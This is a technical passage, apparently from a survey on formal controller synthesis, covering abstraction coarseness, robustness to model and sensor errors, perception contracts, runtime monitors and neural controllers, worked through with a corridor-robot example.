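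A small average distance at each instant doesn't guarantee much about a whole run. If the average is 0.05 degrees, the chance of being at least 0.5 degrees off is at most 10% at any one instant, but over ten instants these chances could add up to 100%. *Symbolic control of stochastic systems via approximately bisimilar finite abstractions* (2013) therefore limits its use of relations that hold separately at each instant to properties that can be judged at a single instant. "Always stay within the range" depends on the whole run, which a worst-case margin like c/(1 − L) covers, although that margin is larger.

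The table shows how much of a safety guarantee for the abstraction carries over to the concrete system.

| Relation | Safety for N steps | Safety without a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| ε-approximate | Yes, with a margin of ε | Yes, with the same margin |
| Error of up to c per step that never fades | Yes, with a margin of Nc | No |
| Exact probabilistic, alternating or not | At least the same worst-case probability | The same, but this probability is often zero |
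| (ε, δ) with δ above zero | Margin of ε, and up to 1 − (1 − δ)^(N+1) less probability | Generally no |
| Bound on the average distance at each instant | Only by adding up the chances of failure at all instants | No |

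## How conservatism grows with the coarseness of the abstraction

Engineers can keep a model small by using an approximate relation, which weakens the guarantee, or by keeping an exact relation and making the cells larger. With larger cells, whatever the algorithm certifies is still true, but it certifies fewer of the tasks that the robot could perform safely. This loss is called *conservatism*. It matters particularly for unseen tasks, because engineers who build the abstraction once must choose the cell width η before they know the task.

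### Where the losses come from

If the corridor robot starts anywhere in the first one-metre cell and applies +1 three times, it ends up between 2.4 and 4.6 metres. The abstraction only narrows its position to between 0 and 7 metres. After each step, the abstraction records which cells the robot may have entered but not where in them it could be, so the next step starts from the full width of all those cells. The extra states that the abstraction allows but a robot with this history cannot reach are called *spurious successors*. If the cells are half a metre wide and the robot starts in the first one, the abstraction gives 1.5 to 5 metres, and the true range is 2.4 to 4.1 metres.

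In *Lazy Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis*, Hsu, Majumdar and colleagues (2018) attribute a cell's multiple successors to the disturbance and to the state's unknown position inside the cell. Smaller cells reduce only the effect of the unknown position.

Two further losses come from cautious labelling and from applying one input everywhere in a cell, which the interface for the parking bay avoided.

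### The corridor on five grids

Together, these losses set a minimum length for the free stretch in which a controller can keep the robot. Suppose crates leave a stretch free from 0 to ℓ metres, and the robot has to stay in it forever using the inputs −1, 0 and +1. Input 0 is safe from 0.2 to ℓ − 0.2, and +1 is safe up to ℓ − 1.2. A robot closer than 0.2 metres to the left end has to apply +1, so ℓ − 1.2 must be at least 0.2. The minimum length is therefore 1.4 metres.

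If the controller is given only the robot's cell, it must apply +1 in the leftmost cell, because a robot at the left end could hit the crate with input 0. A robot at the right end of that cell may then travel as far as η + 1.2. The stretch must be at least this long and consist of whole cells. For cells at least 0.2 metres wide, these two conditions are also sufficient if the controller applies −1 in the last cell and 0 in all the cells between.

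With η = 1, the robot needs 2.2 metres, which rounds up to 3. Of the 1.6 metres lost, 0.8 come from using one input for a whole cell, and the other 0.8 from rounding the successors and the free space to whole cells.

Real crates rarely line up with the grid, so a gap is certain to contain a certified stretch, wherever the gap lies, only if it is at least one cell longer than that stretch. The last column of the table gives the number of cells for a drone that follows the same rule along each axis of a 10-metre cube.

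| Cell width η (m) | Lost to one input per cell (m) | Lost to rounding (m) | Shortest certified stretch (m) | Shortest gap certified in any position (m) | Cells in the cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1,000 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 4,096 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 8,000 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 64,000 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 125,000 |

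The 0.2-metre grid reaches the true minimum because the robot's step and the floor's error are both whole numbers of cells, so nothing needs rounding.

### Why a finer grid can do worse

The 0.6-metre grid certifies a shorter stretch than the 0.5-metre grid and has about half as many cells in the cube. The 0.6-metre grid requires 1.8 metres, which is exactly three cells, while the 0.5-metre grid requires 1.7 metres, which rounds up to four cells, or 2 metres.

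Neither grid is better for every task. If the free floor runs from 3 to 4.8 metres, the 0.6-metre grid certifies it and the 0.5-metre grid doesn't. If it runs from 1.5 to 3.5 metres, the 0.5-metre grid certifies all of it, but only two whole cells of the 0.6-metre grid fit inside, which is too few to certify it.

A finer grid is guaranteed to be at least as good as a coarser one only if it is *nested* in it, meaning that it subdivides the coarser cells. Each small cell can then use the input of the large cell that contains it. Its successors lie within those of the large cell, and if the large cell is free of obstacles, so is the small one. Every controller for the coarse grid therefore works on the fine grid too. When successors are computed numerically, Hsu and colleagues also require that the method not return a larger set for a small cell than for the large cell around it. Many standard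 methods satisfy this condition.

Even nested refinement may bring no improvement at first. Halving the 0.25-metre cells to 0.125 and again to 0.0625 leaves the shortest certified stretch at 1.5 metres, although smaller cells fit more closely around crates in awkward positions.

### The price of small cells

Halving the cell width η doubles the number of cells along each axis, so the total in n dimensions grows in proportion to (1/η)ⁿ. With 50 divisions per axis, adding the drone's three velocities to its state raises the number of cells from 125,000 to more than 15 billion.

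The number of arrows grows even faster. In the corridor, +1 leads from a 0.2-metre cell to three others, but from a 0.05-metre cell to nine, because the floor's error spreads over more cells. The drone has three such axes, so these numbers become 27 and 729.

Liu (2018), in *Robust Abstractions for Control Synthesis*, gives figures for a simulated vehicle with two position coordinates and a heading. With η = 0.2 and no disturbance, the abstraction had 12,880 states and about 3 million transitions, and the whole computation took 16 seconds. With η = 0.05 and a disturbance of up to 0.05, it had 782,691 states and 1.7 billion transitions, and the computation took 77 minutes. Both the grid and the disturbance changed, so not all of the increase comes from the smaller cells.

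### What refinement can promise

Since smaller cells take so much computation, engineers want to know whether shrinking them will eventually produce a controller if one exists. Liu proved that it will, provided the task could still be done under a slightly larger disturbance and with slightly stricter labels. This property is called *robust completeness*.

Let δ₁ be the largest error that the robot has to tolerate and δ₂ a larger error under which the task would still be possible. Let K be a bound on how much one step can magnify a small difference in position or input. If μ is the spacing of the inputs on their own grid and e is the numerical error in the computed successors, the theorem needs

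δ₁ + K(η + μ) + η + e ≤ δ₂.

The proof treats imprecision in the abstraction as additional disturbance. Not knowing where the robot is in its cell contributes Kη, rounding the input contributes Kμ, and rounding the successors to whole cells contributes another η. A controller that could tolerate δ₂ can tolerate these errors on top of δ₁. The theorem treats labels similarly, by requiring that the task remain possible when every obstacle is a little thicker and every goal a little smaller.

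For the corridor, K = 1, the three inputs need no rounding, and we can compute the successors exactly, so the condition becomes 0.2 + 2η ≤ δ₂. With η = 0.05, the theorem covers every task that the robot could still perform with errors of 0.3 metres and crates slightly more than 0.1 metres thicker on each side. Errors of 0.3 metres raise the minimum stretch to 1.6 metres, so the theorem covers gaps longer than 1.8 metres. The grid certifies every gap of at least 1.45 metres, so the bound is itself quite conservative.

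The other premises are mild. The state and input sets must be bounded and closed, and the dynamics must be *locally Lipschitz*, which ensures that K exists. Any differentiable model with bounded derivatives meets the Lipschitz condition. Unlike the approximate bisimulations of the previous section, Liu's result does not assume that errors fade over time. *Robust Decidability of Sampled-Data Control of Nonlinear Systems with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Liu, 2019) extends the result to systems that move continuously between samples. *Robustly Complete Finite-State Abstractions for Control Synthesis of Stochastic Systems* (Meng and Liu, 2023) extends it to random disturbances, for which Meng and Liu say unnecessary transitions are difficult to quantify.

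The most important premise is the spare tolerance. A gap of exactly 1.4 metres leaves none, since any error above 0.2 metres makes the task impossible. The 0.2-metre grid can certify this gap if the gap lines up with the cells. But an engineer who starts with 0.25-metre cells and keeps halving them will never certify it, because no whole number of cells of any of these sizes adds up to 1.4 metres, and the task is impossible in any shorter gap.

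Liu's procedure always stops, and it either constructs a controller for errors up to δ₁ or shows that none exists for errors up to δ₂. In the second case, the task may still be possible on the real floor. Saoud, Makdesi and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems*, raise this objection to completeness results for a perturbed system.

The main difficulty with unseen tasks is that no single grid is fine enough for all of them, even though every task with some spare tolerance has a grid that is fine enough for it. With η fixed at 0.5, the corridor condition gives δ₂ = 1.2, so the theorem covers only tasks that the robot could still perform if its errors were six times as large. For any cell size, two crates can be so close together that the robot has some spare tolerance but too little for the theorem to apply. Engineers can therefore choose the grid in advance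 only by assuming a minimum tolerance for all future tasks, which they can't derive from the robot alone.

### Small cells only where they are needed

Most of a workspace is open floor, where large cells are enough. Hsu and colleagues use several layers, with the cells in each layer twice as wide as those in the layer below. They also double the sampling time with each layer, which removes loops like the one that blocked the reachability game with one-metre cells. Two +1 steps in a row take the robot from cell 3 to cell 4, 5 or 6.

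For a task with a goal, their algorithm first expands the winning region as far as possible with the largest cells. When the region stops growing, for example in front of a narrow passage, the algorithm switches to smaller cells and computes transitions only near the region's edge. After a few steps it returns to the large cells.

Hsu and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that can drive and turn, with a disturbance, obstacles and a target. Using only the finest cells took 3,408 seconds. Using three layers took 2,701 seconds with all transitions computed in advance and 609 seconds with the lazy version. Nearly all of that last reduction came from computing fewer transitions. The lazy version's advantage disappeared as obstacles were added. With twenty obstacles, it had to explore the whole workspace in the finest layer and was slightly slower than computing all transitions in advance.

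The lazy algorithm is complete only relative to its finest layer. It finds a controller wherever synthesis on that layer alone would. Engineers can use the time it saves to make that layer finer.

Large cells can also be useless for a particular task. In *Lazy Abstraction-Based Control for Safety Specifications*, the same group controls a voltage converter whose safe region is a square with sides of 0.4. The finest cells are 0.0005 wide. An earlier layered method could use at most four layers with the coarsest still contributing, while the lazy method could use seven. The lazy method's large cells can rely on smaller safe cells around them, whereas the earlier method accepted large cells only if they formed a safe region by themselves. At the eighth layer, the cells are 0.064 wide, so only about six fit across the square, and they produced no winning region.

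Mattila, Mo and Murray (2015), in *An Iterative Abstraction Algorithm for Reactive Correct-by-Construction Controller Synthesis*, decide where to refine the abstraction by solving two games. The pessimistic model allows a transition between two cells only if every point in the first can be steered into the second, while the optimistic model requires only one such point. A controller can win in the real system from any state that wins in the pessimistic model, and no controller can win from a state that loses in the optimistic model. The algorithm subdivides only the remaining cells, called the "maybe" set. When it refuses a task, it can therefore prove that the task is impossible, though the method assumes that no disturbances affect the system's motion.

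Mattila and colleagues note that an abstraction built without a specification typically needs equally fine cells everywhere. Their abstraction needs less computation but, like lazy abstractions, is tailored to one task. Li, Sun and Liu (2021), in *A Specification-Guided Framework for Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Systems*, also use the specification to guide synthesis, and prove that their method is complete under suitable conditions.

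### Changing the precision during synthesis

Kim, Arcak and Seshia (2019), in *Flexible Computational Pipelines for Robust Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis*, adjust the precision while solving the game. They represent each coordinate as a string of bits, and each additional bit halves the cell, so the grids are nested. Dropping a bit makes the model smaller but can add successors or make inputs unavailable.

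In a simulation of a small vehicle that has to reach a square, the algorithm dropped bits whenever the data structure for the winning region grew beyond 3,000 nodes. Each time, it selected the coordinate whose coarsening would shrink the region least. This reduced memory use but left fewer states in the computed winning region. The result is still sound, because every state that remains in the region is winning.

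They also obtain small cells from large ones that overlap. Under +1, the one-metre corridor cell from 3 to 4 metres has successors from 3.8 to 5.2, and the one from 3.5 to 4.5 has successors from 4.3 to 5.7. A robot between 3.5 and 4 metres is in both cells, so its next position must lie in both ranges, between 4.3 and 5.2. Computing the successors of the half-metre cell from 3.5 to 4 gives the same range.

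Two grids of one-metre cells, shifted by half a metre along every axis, therefore give half-metre precision. In the cube, this takes about 2,000 computations instead of 8,000, and in six dimensions it reduces the number of computations by a factor of 32. For nonlinear systems, the combined ranges may be somewhat larger than those computed directly. Using two grids reduces the computation needed to build the abstraction but not the number of cells in the game. Since the construction does not depend on the task, engineers can use it to build an abstraction for many tasks.

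### Bounds from both sides for monotone systems

Saoud and colleagues (August 2026) determine how much of a refusal is due to the grid. Their method applies to *monotone* systems, in which a larger state, input or disturbance never leads to a smaller next state. The corridor robot is monotone because if it starts further right, it also ends further right under the same input and error.

In such a system, the worst case for a limit such as "stay below 15" always starts from the upper corner of a cell. Saoud and colleagues therefore build two abstractions on the same grid. The upper one follows the upper corner of each cell under the largest disturbance, and the lower one follows the lower corner under the same disturbance. If the upper abstraction has a winning controller, so does the real system, and if the lower one has none, neither does the real system. A task remains undecided only when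 the lower abstraction has a winning controller and the upper one does not.

The difference between the two depends on the cell width in a known way. If αᵢⱼ bounds how strongly coordinate j affects the next value of coordinate i, then a precision of εᵢ needs cell widths that satisfy

εᵢ ≥ αᵢ₁η₁ + αᵢ₂η₂ + … + αᵢₙηₙ.

An engineer can thus choose the precision first and calculate the grid from it.

Their example is a car that must not hit the car in front or exceed 15 metres per second. With a grid of 20 × 14 cells, the region certified by the upper abstraction was clearly smaller than the true safe region, which can be calculated exactly for this problem. With 280 × 60 cells, sixty times as many, the two regions were almost the same.

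This method depends on the dynamics and also requires the specification to be *lower-closed*, meaning that if a run is acceptable, every run that stays below it is too. Speed limits and "stay left of the crate" have this form, as does a safe following distance if we reverse the order for distance. "Stay between two crates" does not, because a robot further to the left may hit the other crate. Saoud and colleagues say that analogous results hold for upper-closed specifications, so each crate could be handled separately. But the example with two walls showed that certificates for single obstacles can't be combined into a guarantee for all of them. The method therefore doesn't cover the stretches in the table above, or most floor plans with obstacles on several sides.

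### Refusals decided before the task is known

Suppose the engineers choose half-metre cells for the corridor and then send the robot to buildings they have never seen. If the crates leave a gap between 1.4 and 2 metres wide, the robot could stay in it safely, but the algorithm will always reject it. The algorithm will accept any gap of 2.5 metres or more.

For gaps between 2 and 2.5 metres long, whether the algorithm certifies the gap depends on where the crates stand. It certifies a gap from 3 to 5.2 metres, but refuses the same gap if both crates are moved 10 centimetres to the right, even though the robot and the difficulty of the task haven't changed. If 2.2-metre gaps occur at random positions, the algorithm accepts 40% of them.

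These refusals are safe, but they can make a robot useless in a building with narrow passages. A designer who knows that no gap will be shorter than 1.75 metres can choose 0.25-metre cells and avoid all of these refusals. Without such knowledge, nested grids at least allow a second attempt. Everything certified on the coarse grid remains valid on the finer one, so the robot can use the coarse abstraction for most tasks and compute smaller cells only after a refusal, if it has time to wait.

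## When the dynamics or the sensors differ from the model

A certificate based on a wrong model can lead to damage because the robot acts on a proof with a false premise, whereas a grid that is too coarse only keeps the robot from doing a task. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a survey of the assumptions behind such proofs, treats each assumption as true or false of a particular model paired with a particular real system. A change in the real system can therefore invalidate a guarantee even if the model and the proof stay the same.

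In machine learning, *distribution shift* means any difference between the conditions in which a component was trained or tested and those in which it is used. The effect on a simulation relation depends on which conditions have changed.

| What changes | Example in the corridor | Does the relation still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and obstacles | Somebody moves a crate | Yes |
| The states the robot visits | A new controller uses a stretch that the old one avoided | Yes, inside the modelled region |
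| The dynamics | The floor is wet and errors reach 0.3 metres | Only within a margin |
| The observations | The sensor is off by 10 centimetres | Only if the relation allowed for it |

New goals and obstacles change the labels and usually the controller, but not the relation. Learned policies often do badly in states they rarely visited in training. Within the model, a relation holds even where no robot has been, because its conditions cover every position in every cell. At the edge of the modelled region, Reissig and colleagues add unbounded cells that cover the rest of the space and have no available inputs, so a winning controller has to stay out of them.

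But the dynamics can also be different in unfamiliar states. The model's figure of 0.2 metres for the floor's error came from measurement. If someone measured the error only in the left half of the corridor, and the right half has smoother tiles, then the relation is correct for the model but wrong for the right half.

### A wet floor

Rounding to whole cells can let the relation tolerate larger errors. With one-metre cells, the input +1 has arrows from cell i to cells i, i + 1 and i + 2. The engineers drew these arrows for errors of up to 0.2 metres, but errors of up to a full metre lead to the same three cells. When 1/η is a whole number, as it is here, each input moves a cell by a whole number of cells, and only the error needs rounding. The relation then tolerates errors up to the *disturbance margin*, which is 0.2 metres rounded up to a whole number of cells. The margin is 1 metre for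 one-metre cells, 0.5 for half-metre cells, 0.25 for quarter-metre cells and 0.2 for cells of 0.2 metres.

Suppose the floor gets wet and errors reach 0.3 metres. Of the four certificates, only those from the two coarser grids still hold. The shortest stretch in which any controller can keep the robot grows from 1.4 metres to 1.6. The finest grid certified a stretch of 1.4 metres, so its controller is now unsafe. When the robot is 0.2 metres from the left end, the controller applies 0, and an error of −0.3 metres carries the robot 0.1 metres into the crate.

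Coarse cells therefore certify fewer tasks but tolerate larger errors, and in the corridor this tradeoff is exact. If errors can reach d metres, the true minimum stretch is 1 + 2d metres. Putting each grid's margin into this formula gives 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.4 metres, which are the shortest stretches that the four grids certify. Half-metre cells need 2 metres because they guard against errors of up to half a metre, even if nobody wants that protection. An engineer can get the same protection from quarter-metre cells by assuming errors of up to 0.5 metres when drawing the arrows, and the shortest certified stretch is again 2 metres.

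Choosing the margin deliberately is better than relying on rounding, which can leave no margin even on a coarse grid. With 0.6-metre cells, a robot just short of 0.6 metres that applies +1 reaches at most 1.8 metres, which is a cell boundary. Any error above 0.2 carries it into a cell that has no arrow. On this grid, the controller for a free stretch of 1.8 metres applies +1 in the first cell, so it can drive the robot into the crate on the wet floor.

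The interface that steered the robot into the parking bay has less margin for error than plain half-metre cells. It always steers towards the centre of a cell, 0.25 metres from each edge, so errors of 0.3 metres break the simulation relation.

In systems that move continuously, a disturbance can also grow between samples. Reissig and colleagues start with a cell of half-width r and a disturbance of up to w in the rate of change, and bound how far the system can be from the predicted centre after time τ. For a single coordinate, the bound is

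β = e^(Lτ) r + ∫₀^τ e^(Ls) w ds,

where L limits how fast neighbouring trajectories separate. If L = 0, the disturbance adds τw. If L = 1 and τ = 1, it adds about 1.7w, so underestimating w does more harm where trajectories diverge. In their maze example, Reissig and colleagues set w to zero. The patrol certificate thus covers a vehicle that follows its equations exactly, and tolerates slipping only as far as rounding happens to allow.

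All these methods, like Badings and Abate's relation for unknown coefficients, need a limit, set in advance, on how far the system can differ from the model. A wetter floor can push the difference past that limit.

### What a controller can survive

A broken relation invalidates the proof, but the robot may still be safe. For example, the controller for the 3-metre stretch applies +1 in the first metre, 0 in the second and −1 in the third. An engineer can also verify it on the quarter-metre grid, where the relation holds only for errors of up to 0.25 metres. That proof doesn't apply on the wet floor, where errors can be larger, but the proof on the one-metre grid shows that the robot stays within the stretch for any error of up to a metre.

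Meira-Góes, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *On tolerance of discrete systems with respect to transition perturbations*, compute how much a system can deviate from its model before a finished controller fails. They represent a deviation as a set of extra arrows in the model. The controller tolerates the deviation if the system with these arrows still satisfies its specification, and the controller's *tolerance* is the set of the largest such deviations. For the 3-metre controller on the quarter-metre grid, an engineer would add arrows one cell further out on each side, then another, until the controller fails. It tolerates arrows that reach up to four cells beyond the intended one, so the margin is again one metre.

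Their example has two drones that move between locations around a building. One is assumed to patrol clockwise at all times, and the other must never be in the same location as the patrol. One controller keeps the second drone in a side location most of the time and lets it out only when the patrol is far away. Another has it trail two steps behind the patrol. Both controllers are correct if the patrol goes clockwise. If the patrol turns round, only the first is still safe, but an ordinary correctness proof does not reveal this difference.

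For requirements of the form "never enter a bad state", a single largest deviation represents all the tolerable ones. Meira-Góes and colleagues find it by searching the reachable states, and they can also synthesize the most tolerant controller for these requirements. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) likewise describes safe deviations by transitions instead of whole behaviours, so a designer can see which individual environment moves are harmless.

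These computations require a finite model. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) search in simulation for small changes to the system that make a controller trained by reinforcement learning violate its requirement (*Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*). Any such change they find is a definite counterexample in the simulator, but finding none does not prove that none exists.

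### An inaccurate sensor

Suppose the position sensor is off by up to e metres. The robot at x reports z = x + s, where s is the sensor's error, and the controller sees the cell that contains z. After the next step, the robot reports

z′ = z + u + w + s′ − s.

The change in reported position can therefore be off by up to |w| + 2e. One e comes from the old reading, because the robot may not have started at the reported position, and the other comes from the new reading. With half-metre cells, the relation holds if |w| + 2e is at most 0.5 metres.

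| Cell width η (m) | Largest floor error with a perfect sensor (m) | Largest sensor error, dry floor (m) | Largest sensor error, wet floor (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.025 | Relation fails |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | Relation fails |

The labels must also allow for sensor error. A cell can be labeled free only if every position the sensor could report as that cell is free, so obstacles must be e farther away.

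Reissig and colleagues use a four-state plant to show that it is wrong to treat the sensor's error as an extra disturbance and add it to the motion, which gives |w| + e. The plant has to reach state d, and the sensor can confuse states b and c. The controller applies input 1 when the sensor reports b and input 0 when it reports c. If the model treats a misreading as a real jump between b and c, the controller always succeeds in the model, because its input is right for the state the plant has jumped to. On the real plant, the sensor can keep reporting b while the plant is in c. The controller then keeps applying 1, which leaves the plant in c, so the plant never reaches d.

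Reissig and colleagues include the measurement error in the quantizer, so that each state is related to every cell the sensor might report for it. The controller then has to be correct for each of these readings. They conclude that any synthesis method that assumes exactly one reading for each state produces controllers that are not robust to measurement errors.

### Cameras and perception contracts

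All of this requires an error bound e that holds in every state. The maker of a laser rangefinder can derive one from the physics of the device. Engineers cannot derive one for a neural network that estimates position from camera images. Its error depends on the light, the weather and whatever else is in view, and they can measure it only on images they have. A new image may produce a larger error than any they measured.

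A *perception contract* is an attempt to obtain a usable bound from data. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it as a map M that gives a set M(x) of permitted readings for each state x, and impose two conditions:

1. *Conformance*: in every state and environment considered, the network's reading lies in M(x).
2. *Correctness*: the machine stays safe if the readings are arbitrary members of M(x).

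For the corridor sensor, M(x) is the interval from x − e to x + e. A larger M makes conformance easier to achieve and correctness harder to prove. Engineers can prove correctness from the dynamics and the controller, but they have to estimate conformance from samples.

Li and colleagues applied this to a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. Their algorithm starts with a range of lighting conditions, learns a contract from sample images and tries to prove that the aircraft stays inside its approach corridor. When the proof fails, it splits the set of starting positions, discards lighting conditions with large errors and tries again. After twelve rounds it had a proof for the remaining conditions. Some of the discarded conditions are not obvious, such as nearly normal ambient light with the sun at certain angles, where glare hid the runway markings. The same sun angles helped when the ambient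 light was lower.

The aircraft met the requirement in all 30 simulated landings under the remaining conditions, but failed in eight of 10 landings under discarded conditions. In a second study, a drone flying through gates succeeded in all 20 flights under the certified conditions and failed in 19 of 20 outside them.

The theorem behind it, however, requires every reading to conform, but the aircraft's contract held for only 92.4% of the samples. On data from 30 random landings it held for 98.6%, which leaves about 14 nonconforming readings per landing. The theorem therefore did not cover a typical landing, even though the landing ended well. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, the statistical bound on conformance also assumes that new images come from the same distribution as the samples, so it may not hold in conditions that nobody sampled, where a designer most needs it.

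In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) measured how a change in observations alone affects safety. They simulated a car following another car in 54 scenarios, which combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers. The car was safe in all of them when it had perfect position data. When neural networks read the camera instead, with the same dynamics and controllers, the car was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear skies. In the other 45, which had rain, fog or darkness, it hit the car in front or left its lane.

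The remedy uses a contract in reverse, going from a reading to the states that could have produced it. A second network outputs a set of such states, and the controller acts as if the car were in the riskiest of them. If the set always contains the true state, and an action that is safe in a risky state is also safe in a less risky one, the car stays safe. This prevented failure in 33 of the 45 scenarios and lengthened the drives by 2.8% on average. In the other 12, the true state was at times outside the set, so the premise of the theorem was false. Nine of those 12 involved the same controller, which suggests that whether a contract holds in practice also depends on where the controller takes the car.

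A new controller changes how often the machine is in each state, but not how often the network misreads a given state. A statistical method that pools all images can lose its guarantee when the controller changes, because the mix of states changes too. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) separates state frequency from misreading rates by estimating an interval for the probability of each reading in each state. These intervals don't depend on the controller, but they do depend on the weather, which changes the misreading rates.

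The intervals are wide unless there are many images. Suppose engineers test a camera in the corridor's ten one-metre cells with 1,000 images per cell and want 95% confidence in all 100 intervals at once. If a misreading never occurs in the test, the upper limit on its rate is still about 0.8%. If fog later raises the true rate to 5%, the guarantee no longer applies, and the engineers could not detect this from the old images.

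### Noticing that the model is wrong

If engineers cannot rule out a shift in advance, they can monitor for it, most directly by checking each move against the abstraction. The relation has failed if the robot applies u in cell y and the next reported cell is not one of the successors in Δ₂(y, u).

On the quarter-metre grid with the input 0, a robot between 3 and 3.25 metres should next report a position between 2.75 and 3.5 metres. An error of 0.3 metres to the right takes it past 3.5 only if it started in the last 5 centimetres of the cell, so this monitor would miss most errors of that size. If the sensor is accurate, missing them does no harm, because as long as every reported move has an arrow, the run so far is a run of the abstraction and the robot is still in a winning cell. But when a move without an arrow occurs, it may already have ended in a crate by the time the monitor detects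 it.

*AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) distinguishes detecting a violation from preventing harm. Periodic checks can't prevent harm if an assumption can fail arbitrarily fast before an irreversible action, so prevention needs a limit on how much can change between checks. The disturbance margin can help. With half-metre cells and an accurate sensor, the relation remains valid for errors up to 0.5 metres, and a monitor can raise the alarm as soon as an error exceeds 0.2 metres. This gives a useful warning if the floor gets worse gradually, but not if the first large error is 0.6 metres.

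A monitor can also check only what the sensor reports. If a camera always places the robot half a metre too far left, the errors in the old and new position readings cancel, and each reported move looks correct while the robot drives into a crate on its right. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* recommends that a monitor mark each assumption as "established", "violated" or "unknown". Without a second, independent position measurement, the monitor would have to mark the camera's accuracy as "unknown".

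When a model is probabilistic, one unlikely transition is only weak evidence that the model is wrong, so monitors have to accumulate evidence. *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's predictions with what the system does next and maintains an interval estimate of how well they agree. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) turns the comparison into a betting game. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each next state, at odds that give it no expected gain if the model is correct. It raises an alarm when its stake reaches 1/α. If the model is correct, the probability of a false alarm is at most α, however long the system runs.

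Their example is an agent on a line of cells that moves in the intended direction with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The model allows success probabilities from 0.65 to 0.85. A wind that the model omits raises the success probability to 0.95 for moves to the right and lowers it to 0.55 for moves to the left. On each move to the right, the monitor can place a bet that multiplies its stake by 1.1 on success and by 0.4 on a slip. At the highest success probability the model allows, the expected factor is 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, so the stake is not expected to grow if the model holds. In the wind, the stake grows by about 4.6% per move to the right in the long run and reaches 20, the alarm level for α = 0.05, after roughly 67 such moves.

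A monitor that ignored the direction would not detect the wind if the agent moved left and right equally often, because the average success rate would still be 0.75. Kurečka and colleagues therefore let the monitor use additional information, such as the agent's coordinates. In their grid worlds, this nearly doubled the number of runs in which the monitor detected the wind.

They tested their monitors on 925 combinations of system and model, with runs of 10,000 steps, and compared them with an ideal monitor that is given the true probabilities. Among the runs in which the ideal monitor raised an alarm, their general-purpose monitor missed 5.0%, a monitor based on the scoring method of Henzinger and colleagues missed 15.8%, and one that estimates each transition separately missed 21.5%. False alarms stayed below the permitted 5% in every test. The absence of an alarm is evidence for the model,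 but not proof that it is right.

Real software also deviates from its verified model in ordinary operation. In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, Ishii (2026) studied the component that steers a vehicle along a planned path in Autoware, an open-source driving system. He proved safety and progress for a simplified vehicle that may choose any curvature and acceleration within limits, then checked recorded simulator runs against the assumptions of the proof. The software reached its targets to within 0.2 to 0.4 metres in position and 0.8 metres per second in speed, so a proof that assumed greater accuracy would not apply. Because the check ran on recordings, it tested whether the proof fits the software but could not protect the vehicle during the drive.

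A monitor that strictly checks a system against its model may reject nearly all of the system's behavior. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes a safety filter that was supposed to intervene only while the car behaved as the model predicts. The simulator differed so much from the model that this condition would have switched the filter off in most states. The researchers instead checked whether the car was still in the set of states that the proof shows it stays in. The filter then works in more states, but it no longer tests whether the car moves as the proof assumes.

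After an alarm, the robot needs a response that is safe under the changed conditions, and stopping may not be safe. On the wet floor, the corridor robot still slides up to 0.3 metres per step when the input is 0. In a 1.5-metre gap it has no safe sequence of inputs, so the monitor has to raise the alarm before the robot enters the gap.

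## Neural networks trained to stay inside an abstraction

Unlike a synthesis algorithm, a neural network can choose inputs whose consequences the abstraction doesn't cover, so a relation proved beforehand doesn't by itself protect a robot that the network controls. Designers can check each output while the robot runs, or restrict the network in training so that the abstraction covers everything the network might do. Sun and Shoukry took the second approach for their planner, which assembles a controller from a library of small networks once it receives the task. They first described the planner in 2022 and published an extended version in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* in 2024.

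### Families of functions as abstract inputs

The networks consist of rectified linear units, which output max(z, 0) for a weighted sum z of their inputs. Such a network computes a continuous function made of flat pieces. It divides the states into regions, and in each region the robot's input is u = Kx + b, with K and b fixed. In the corridor, each piece is a line u = kx + b. The interface that steered the robot to the middle of the parking bay used the line u = 5.25 − x, with k = −1 and b = 5.25.

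Sun and Shoukry divide the states into cells and the possible values of K and b into boxes. Each box defines a *family* of functions, which contains every function whose pieces all have their K and b in that box. The families are the inputs of the abstraction, and the network is the interface. The abstract controller picks a family for the current cell, and a network from that family turns the robot's exact position into a concrete input.

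The boxes may have to be very small. In the parking bay, with errors of up to 0.2 metres, the line u = 5.25 − x leaves 5 centimetres to spare on each side. If k and b can each be off by a, then at 5.5 metres the input can be off by 5.5a + a = 6.5a, so a can be at most 0.0077. If k ranges from −2 to 0 and b from 0 to 10, boxes of this size give more than 80,000 families for each cell. Most of them are needed only because position is measured from the end of the corridor, which multiplies any error in k by up to 5.5. If position were measured from the middle of the cell, 625 families would be enough.

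### Projecting the last layer

Ordinary training doesn't keep a network in its family, so Sun and Shoukry add a *projection*, which makes the smallest change to the weights that brings every piece of the function inside the cell into the box.

The hidden layers of the network determine where the pieces meet, and the last layer determines the slope and height of each piece. The projection changes only the last layer, so the regions stay where they are, and the K and b of each piece depend linearly on the weights being changed. The requirement that all the pieces stay in the box is then a set of linear inequalities. The measure of change is an upper bound on how far the network's output moves anywhere in the cell. This bound is largest at a corner of one of the regions, so only finitely many points need checking. The problem is therefore a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently.

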